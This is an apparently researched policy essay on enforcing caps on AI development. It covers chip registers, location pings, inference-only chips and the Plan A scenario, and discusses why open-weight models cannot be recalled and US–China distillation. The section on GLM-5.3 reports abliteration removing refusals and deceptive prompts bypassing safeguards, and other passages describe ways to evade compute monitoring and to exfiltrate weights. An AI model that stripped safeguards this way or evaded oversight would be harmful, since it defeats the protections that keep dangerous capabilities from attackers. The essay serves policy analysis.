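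Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement and might win some Republican votes. It would need better drafting than the present bill, which uses the term once and doesn't define it. A ban on full self-improvement would affect nobody until a company came close to it, and prosecutors would then have to prove that people had stopped playing a meaningful part in the work. A compulsory waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would be easier to enforce, but it would slow self-improvement without banning it.

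## Enforcement through chips and data centres

Enforcing any legal cap requires a way to find out when a developer exceeds it. Code and model weights are easy to copy and hide, so most plans for enforcing a cap start with the chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes an early argument for this, a 2024 paper that called computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". This means that inspectors can find and count the chips, and governments can stop people from getting them.

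Very few companies can make these chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and it buys the mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and about 90% of its advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor. The think tank IFP estimates China's AI chip output at only 1–2% of US production in 2026.

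The same four designers used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced processors, so inspectors at the factories would also see many chips for phones and laptops. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that argues for a shutdown, says AI chips look different enough for inspectors to tell them apart.

Training sites are also large. After each training step, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin (Stratechery, *The Inference Shift*). Tens of thousands of chips therefore need very fast links, which are easiest to provide when the chips are close together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. One site, at New Carlisle in Indiana, appears to hold more computing power than all of Europe's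 major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

### How a lower cap changes the search

Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, according to Wing's *The Inference Unbundling*. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose that each one manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak. Then:

100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

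10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same 29 days on 1,000 chips. The table assumes 100 chips per rack, $40,000 per chip, and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 29 days | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Racks | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cost of the chips | $4 billion | $40 million |
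| Power | 140 megawatts | 1.4 megawatts |

A 140-megawatt site needs a major grid connection and is hard to hide from satellites, but ten racks would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would therefore have to watch far smaller sites under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, than under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about nine and a half months, which gives inspectors more time to notice. The MIRI draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster of 16 or more H100s. Sixteen chips would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty starts to require permission, but about five years to reach 10²⁴. The 16-chip threshold leaves a wide margin, but also covers equipment that a university department could own.

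### The steps of a regime

Inspectors cannot check chips they don't know about, so a regime would start with a register in which makers reported every AI chip they produced and who bought it. Governments already do part of this by licensing exports. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that ASML needs a Dutch permit to send its most advanced machines abroad. But export rules do not cover sales within a country. For chips already in use, Fithian suggested to Nautilus that governments could follow tax records, since American businesses lose large deductions if they fail to report equipment that costs millions.

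Owners would then need permission to resell or move their chips. The Chip Security Act would be the closest thing to this in American law. It would require chipmakers to track where advanced AI processors are and to notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. On 3 December 2026 the sponsors got the last approval they needed from congressional leaders to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

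Under the act, a chip's location could be checked by inspections, statements from companies, or electronic "pings". In a ping test, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Somebody who moved the chip could delay the reply but not speed it up.

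The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is the account of Foster, who co-sponsors the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing.

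Inspectors would also visit the data centres. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits and lets the Commerce Department choose another method instead. An owner who knows the date of a visit can move equipment beforehand. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the much more intrusive step of placing American and Chinese inspectors inside every frontier company, free to walk around and to read staff messages and work logs. Governments could start this without new technology, but they would be letting a rival's officials read their leading companies' secrets, which may be harder to accept than any hardware measure.

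Next, developers would declare their training runs. Developers above the European and Californian thresholds already have to disclose some information, but disclosure is patchy elsewhere. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found no public information about which chips were used to train more than 40% of them. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds also impose no duties on inference.

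Checking that a company is doing the work it declares is much harder. A company could report that 50,000 chips were answering customers' questions while it used them to train a model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests limiting the cables between racks, because training needs fast links and inference mostly needs to send out text. Those cables carry about 400 gigabytes per second, and replacing them with 100-megabyte-per-second cables would make the links 4,000 times slower. Simple devices on the cables could also confirm that traffic stayed below an even lower limit, such as 100 kilobytes per second.

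Google's workload suggests that inference could continue under that limit. In late 2025, Google had roughly 3 million H100 equivalents, or 30,000 racks, and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That averages about 6,000 tokens, or 25 kilobytes of text, per rack per second, which is well inside the limit. The method would probably work less well against reinforcement learning, because much of it is inference.

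Lifland and colleagues propose a simpler rule for a temporary pause, requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Inspectors would still have to check that companies complied. Fithian says the tools for this are in development and will take some time to become reliable.

The final step, switching chips off remotely, is still at the research stage. HotHardware describes one idea, a small additional processor with a digital licence that would disable the chip unless a regulator periodically renewed it. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that enforce agreed rules themselves, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and that resist tampering even by governments. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of such designs, was still assessing whether they were feasible and how attackers might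 defeat them. A switch that can stop a country's data centres would also attract hackers. According to PauseAI, ASML's lithography machines already have remote off switches, but using them would only stop new chips from being made.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known as Plan A, combines all these steps. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the design in *Introducing Plan A*, a post in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten.

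The two governments would first take joint control of new chips. They would order designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they did. They would then trace existing chips through sales records. The team expects this to find 98.5% of them. The owners would move these chips to secure data centres called whitesites, where the other country's auditors could check the monitoring equipment. Alexander thinks this equipment needs another one to two years of development. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is small compared with what companies spend on data centres. Each country would continue to regulate its own companies.

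Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out detailed rules under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell chips. Any data centre that trained models would list the size of its training runs in a public database and be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt the work at any time.

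Under Plan A, both countries would enforce a ceiling on capability inside the whitesites and raise it together, at the same rate, until the pause in 2035. The plan does not set a permanent limit on compute.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the mutual off switch, arguing that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before one side uses the switch. If one government thought a training run unsafe and shut down the other's data centres, the other would probably retaliate, so every serious disagreement could become a crisis. A court or a panel of technical experts might help, but each side would have to trust it enough to obey.

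How long a pause can last also depends on the cost of monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause of this kind in which both countries keep adding computing power. As that power grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier faster each month, so the other side needs more and more monitoring to deter it. In the paper's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but even the longest period is well short of the five years that Plan A's pause has to last.

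A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on giant data centres would not stop researchers from finding and publishing an algorithm that made modest hardware dangerous. A member of the team replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow such discoveries. He was reluctant to forbid researchers from sharing ideas, partly because the public would then find it harder to judge the risks. That concern is valid, but openness also has a serious drawback, since a secret project could read everything the legal ones published.

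### Chips that cannot practically train

In October 2026, Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed a ten-year "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch from training-capable chips to inference-only ones and owners would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. How long the pause could last depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The group assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has.

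The plan is technically plausible because training and inference make different demands on a chip. To generate each token, a chip reads many of the model's weights from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with them. By Wing's figures, an H100 generating text performs fewer than 50 trillion operations per second, about 5% of its peak. Yuan and Long (2026) complain in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that buyers can only get the memory they need bundled with arithmetic capacity they don't use. A chip with plenty of memory and much less arithmetic capacity could therefore generate text nearly as fast. It would be slower at reading long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic.

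Slowing the chips' arithmetic would not be enough to prevent large training runs. If each chip in the worked example ran at a twentieth of the speed, 100,000 of them would still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months. Holliday says the chips would also restrict particular operations that training requires, and that makers could set them up to run only approved models.

The most restrictive version builds the model's weights permanently into the chip's circuits. The weights cannot change, so nobody could train the model on such a chip. Taalas, a Toronto company, has already made one. Its HC1 contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and generates about 17,000 tokens per second per user, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a similar design. A frontier model is much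 larger and would need many such chips. Customers also have little reason to buy hardware for a model that will be out of date within months, but a ten-year pause would remove that problem.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest in Mint that countries could let some training continue at "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared work. They acknowledge that governments would need a fairly complete census of existing chips and strict monitoring of chip factories, and that companies with approved models could become monopolists unless regulators restrained them.

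Capability could also keep rising without new training. *Beyond Training* suggests that a system that makes many attempts and reasons for longer might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach a capability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ FLOP. A hardwired pause would make inference cheap and abundant, so existing models could do considerably more than they do now. Agents could also use that inference to search for better training algorithms to use once the pause ended.

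The hardwired pause has an advantage over Plan A if the agreement collapses. Under Plan A, both countries would still have data centres full of chips that could train AI models, so they could start racing at once. Some critics in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* worry about this stockpile. After several years of a hardwired pause, each side would first have to rebuild its supply of such chips. But until the old chips were gone, both plans would depend on the same unfinished tools for checking how those chips were used.

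### Chips outside the system

None of these checks can rule out training in a secret data centre, because inspectors can only check the use of chips they monitor (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

Plan A estimates that 1.5% of existing chips would remain unaccounted for. If a country hid 1.5% of a fleet the size of Google's, it would have 45,000 chips. At the speeds in the worked example, they would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 hours and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 64 days. A hidden stock of that size would make a very low cap nearly impossible to verify. It would matter less under Plan A, which aims to stop a secret project from going far beyond today's frontier. Plan A estimates that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. It puts the chance of the project reaching the level of top human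 experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance of the deal dissolving or badly weakening by then at about 50%.

Smuggling adds to the hidden stock of chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states that large-scale smuggling already undermines American export controls. The Chip Security Act is a response to legally exported chips that later ended up in China. Location checks would show that a chip had moved or stopped responding, but somebody would still have to recover it from a country that may not cooperate. A deal that included China would help, because the government best placed to find the chips would have promised to do so.

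A developer could also spread training over many small sites to avoid inspection. So far, slow links between sites have made this inefficient. According to Alexander, the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it still used specialised AI chips. If a frontier run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the decentralised run took about 10²³, far too little to breach a high cap. But the MIRI draft treaty sets its limit for further training of old models at 10²³ FLOP, so its inspectors would already have to take distributed training seriously.

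Military systems may be the hardest to include. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. He is more hopeful about other kinds of agreement, and argues that research done now could make verification cheaper and less threatening to national security.

### How many computers would a regime have to cover?

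The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in September 2026 that a regime of this kind could not stay small. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of 3- to 30-fold. More companies and countries can afford a given level of capability each year, so regulators who want to control that level have to watch more of them, and eventually ordinary computers as well as AI chips. He sees no clear line between AI and other software, and notes that agencies tend to expand even when technology stands still. He thinks the regime would in effect require a world government, because many nations would have to obey it.

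Hanson's figure is for the cost of producing answers, and the cost of training may fall more slowly. But even if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that now takes 29 days to train on 100,000 chips would need about 2,800 chips to train in the same time two years from now, and about 460 three years from now.

Two months before Hanson's post, Alexander had answered critics who called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian by comparing the rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and these controls have not produced a police state. Chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger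 companies, so he thinks they would be easier to regulate. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, which would hardly matter when the price of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year.

This is a good answer to the claim that inspecting factories and data centres means spying on everybody. It is a weaker answer to Hanson, because a Xanax tablet doesn't become several times as potent every year. Alexander does consider how the rules might spread. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If the production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to limit sales through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Some Astral Codex Ten readers disliked the idea of restrictions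 built into their own computers.

Better algorithms could bring that moment forward. If they became six times more efficient each year, the share of the world's phones and computers needed to train a model as good as today's best would fall from 5–10% to below 0.3% in two years. Plan A has more time than this suggests, because the systems it is meant to prevent are much more powerful than today's. Alexander accepts that the deal could not survive once a few scattered academic supercomputers were enough to train a dangerous model, and he wants it to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Whether the deal lasts that long probably depends more on the plan's restrictions on research than on its control of chips.

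## Why a released model cannot be called back

Chip controls are meant to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes. If a developer breaks a cap anyway and publishes the weights, the authorities can punish the developer, but they may have no way to take the model out of use.

### The steps of a recall

A manufacturer that recalls a product has to find the people who own it, notify them, repair or disable each unit, and check how many units it has reached.

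Recalling a hosted model is fairly easy. Users have accounts, so the developer knows whom to notify. The developer can switch the model off for everyone at once and check its records to see whether the servers still answer requests. But other developers may already have used the model's outputs for distillation, and switching off a service does not delete the weights. The developer still has them, and so may the cloud companies that run the model for it. An inspector could confirm that the service was off, but would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

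With an open-weight model, every step of a recall fails at least partly. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, and Alibaba reported more than 600 million for its Qwen models that September. These totals do not show who holds the models or how many holders there are, since one engineer may download a model fifty times for automated tests while another downloads it once and shares it with a thousand colleagues. The developer can publish a warning, but the holders who most worry regulators would ignore it. The model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot turn it off remotely, and nobody can check that every holder has deleted the file. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of control at release as permanent.

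Microsoft researchers attempted something close to a recall in April 2024. They published a model called WizardLM-2, realised that they had missed a required test for toxic output, and took the weights down within about a day. By then users had downloaded copies, which they posted elsewhere.

### Derived models

People also change the models they download. By September 2025 Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen. Some people fine-tune a model on their own data, and others quantise it, storing each learned number less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, but fine-tuning or quantising the model changes the hash. To find derived versions, the site would have to compare the learned numbers or the models' behaviour, and somebody would have to decide how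 much change makes a new model.

Some changes to a model remove its safeguards. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced in August 2026, refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic's researchers used abliteration on it, which finds the internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. The refusal rate fell to 6%. For a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, it fell to 14%, and the process cost about $4,400 in computing.

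Attackers may not need to edit the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques, such as deceptive prompts, got past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could get it to comply by asking again a few times.

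A derived model can also be more capable than the original. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and this raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on hardened software, from 24.4% to 54.4%. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so even if a government could recall GLM-5.3, another developer with enough skill and computing power could start again from GLM-5.2.

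### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. AISI put it at four to seven months for the open models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure for GLM-5.3 in October near the top of AISI's newer range. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 "significantly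 less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

In 2026, Anthropic used such a lead with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 was publicly available. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

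Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models made the debate over Mythos moot. That seems too strong, because five months is enough time to fix many flaws. But fixes help only once users install them, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

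### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Once an ability is available, it quickly becomes cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of 5- to 10-fold a year.

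Suppose a hacking campaign that needs a withheld model would cost $1 million in computing, and 200 groups that might attempt it could afford that. Suppose also that the number of such groups is inversely proportional to the cost, so 2,000 could afford it at $100,000.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $200,000, 1,000 groups | $40,000, 5,000 groups |
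| 10 times | $100,000, 2,000 groups | $10,000, 20,000 groups |
| 13 times | $77,000, 2,600 groups | $5,900, 34,000 groups |

The example's starting numbers are invented, and it assumes that hacking follows the same trend as science questions and chess puzzles. A real campaign also takes skill and people, which do not get cheaper at this rate. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs, and a reader objected that investors may be subsidising the prices. The decline also slows, because the price of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

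Most importantly, the example depends on attackers being able to get a model with the necessary ability and no effective safeguards. A cheaper hosted model does not help an attacker whom the developer refuses to serve. Attackers can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and it can also be cheap to run. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier.

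### Theft of weights

Thieves can steal a model's weights even if the developer never publishes them. They immediately get the frontier model, perhaps one the developer considered too dangerous to release. A government that stole a model would probably keep quiet about it, so regulators might not know a copy existed.

The files are large but manageable. A model the size of GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters stored at one byte each, takes up about 753 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could carry in about 100 minutes. Some researchers propose slowing training by limiting each rack of chips to sending out 100 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying the file through one rack would take 87 days. However, a thief who controlled many racks could split the file between them, and an employee might carry it out on a drive.

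In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

Each additional data centre that runs a model is another place from which it could be stolen. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects officials to ask whether somebody could steal a model from a poorly protected site, and thinks companies will only be able to answer in probabilities. Under a cap, security has to be in place during training, because an order to delete a forbidden model has little effect if somebody has already copied it.

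### What can still be done after release

A government can ask hosting sites to remove a model. Removal makes the model harder to find, and casual users may give up, but people can still share copies directly. The government can also pressure companies that run open models for paying customers, such as Together and Fireworks, which both offer models from Chinese developers. These companies know which models they serve and could stop quickly. No complete list of such hosts exists, though, because anyone with suitable hardware can become one. A cloud provider that only rents out chips may not know what its customers run on them.

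Licence terms help mainly against companies that want to stay within the law. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A stricter licence would give the developer grounds to sue a business that misused the model, but criminals would ignore the licence.

The main argument for partial removal is that most people lack the hardware to run a large model. GLM-5.3 needs about eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which rent for roughly $30 an hour in total, according to Tom's Hardware. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Tunguz notes. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200s. Most people who download such a model cannot run it themselves, so removing it from the main hosts would stop a large share of its use even if every copy survived. The AI researcher Nathan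 Lambert argues that weights are not enough without the computing power and tools to run them, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

The cost of renting chips may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Tom's Hardware calculates that producing 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 would cost $8,422, but this assumes the chips generate only 100 tokens per second in total, whereas servers normally handle many requests at once. At Z.ai's own price of $4.40 per million output tokens, the same amount would cost $440. Smaller models also catch up with the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind it. Once a model with a dangerous ability can run on such a card, pressure on cloud companies will do little to contain it.

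### What has to happen before release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model and Z.ai could strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was shorter than the five months that defenders had with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards remained weak.

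A developer needs to test modified versions of a model as well as the one it plans to publish, because attackers will change it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking and measured the result. Such a test shows what an attacker with similar skills could do with the model on the day of release, but better fine-tuning methods may appear later.

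Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and AISI removed texts related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of small models. The models still lacked much of that knowledge after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts, a far better result than refusal training usually achieves. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Hacking knowledge would be harder to filter out, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

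If these measures are not good enough, the remaining option is to keep the weights private. A cap would therefore need an approval step before publication, and the regulator would have to account for the ways people might improve the model over many years. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

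### The case for open release

Companies and researchers can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and study its internals, which some safety research requires. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company investigated with GLM-5.2 because guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos, the director of SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods within a week as a criminal gang can.

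The harm so far is hard to measure. According to Lambert (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban on open models. But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model was involved.

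Many users choose open models partly because nobody can withdraw them. A hospital that builds a system on one can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its prices or receives a government order. Customers of the two Anthropic models that went offline in June 2026 had no such protection.

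## Whether one country can hold a limit while others go on

An American cap would not bind the Chinese companies that build many of the best open-weight models, so opponents say it would let China take the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and reports that he said every month counted. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones kept their current pace, the lead would be gone within a year.

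This reasoning assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined that assumption and concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

### How large the American lead is

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capability index, with a range of four to 14 months. This lag measures how long ago the best American models were as capable as the best Chinese models are now. The objection to a cap depends instead on how long China will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this is a forecast and much less certain.

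Other measures of the gap between American and Chinese models give different results. The US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at only 2.7% in March 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported, based on a 39-point difference on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. On the usual rating scale, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is hard to convert into months.

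Epoch AI dates models from their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so a personal estimate in ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) started from computing power instead. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculated that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. From scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, it then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI measured. This agreement gives the estimates some support, though both are rough and could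 match by chance.

If equal multiples of compute bring equal gains, the estimate amounts to:

expected lead in months = 13 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(16)

Each doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months. A 6.5-month gain from distillation therefore equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, or about 5 to 1. With that ratio, the formula predicts a lead of just under eight months, which would leave almost no difference between the predicted and measured leads for distillation to explain. IFP's ratio probably suits the question better because it compares leading laboratories rather than whole countries. Still, the 13-month and 6.5-month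 figures are much less certain than the measured seven months.

### How followers gain from leaders

To distil a model, a developer asks it many questions and trains another model on the answers. This saves computing power, because a follower can train directly on solutions that the leader's model had to find through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

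Chinese companies also appear to distil American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months.

The same month, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies commonly use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Distillation is a standard technique, but the American companies object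 that their terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Toner describes such use as a contractual violation. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, says that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes.

Distillation is only one way followers benefit. ChinaTalk calls these benefits together "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Once one Chinese developer has gained an ability by distillation, others can distil it from that developer's model, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes. A follower can also buy reinforcement learning tasks and specialised data months later, when they are far cheaper, copy proven methods, hire people who know them, or steal secrets. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced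 within seven months despite limited public information. Because followers have these other ways to benefit, ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

Some Chinese executives see this dependence as a weakness. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade the company's AI division to distil other companies' models. According to one Chinese outlet's account, which appears in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

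Events in late 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic began hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests, and says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. Z.ai then missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says lets a model with 750 billion parameters match others three or four times as large. Chinese laboratories can evidently still find improvements of their own. ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and that Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

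### If America limits compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown, starting with limits on what companies may use to build models. The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a cut in compute. The last column represents distillation as a fourfold increase in Chinese chips.

| American compute kept | Ratio to China | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
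|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
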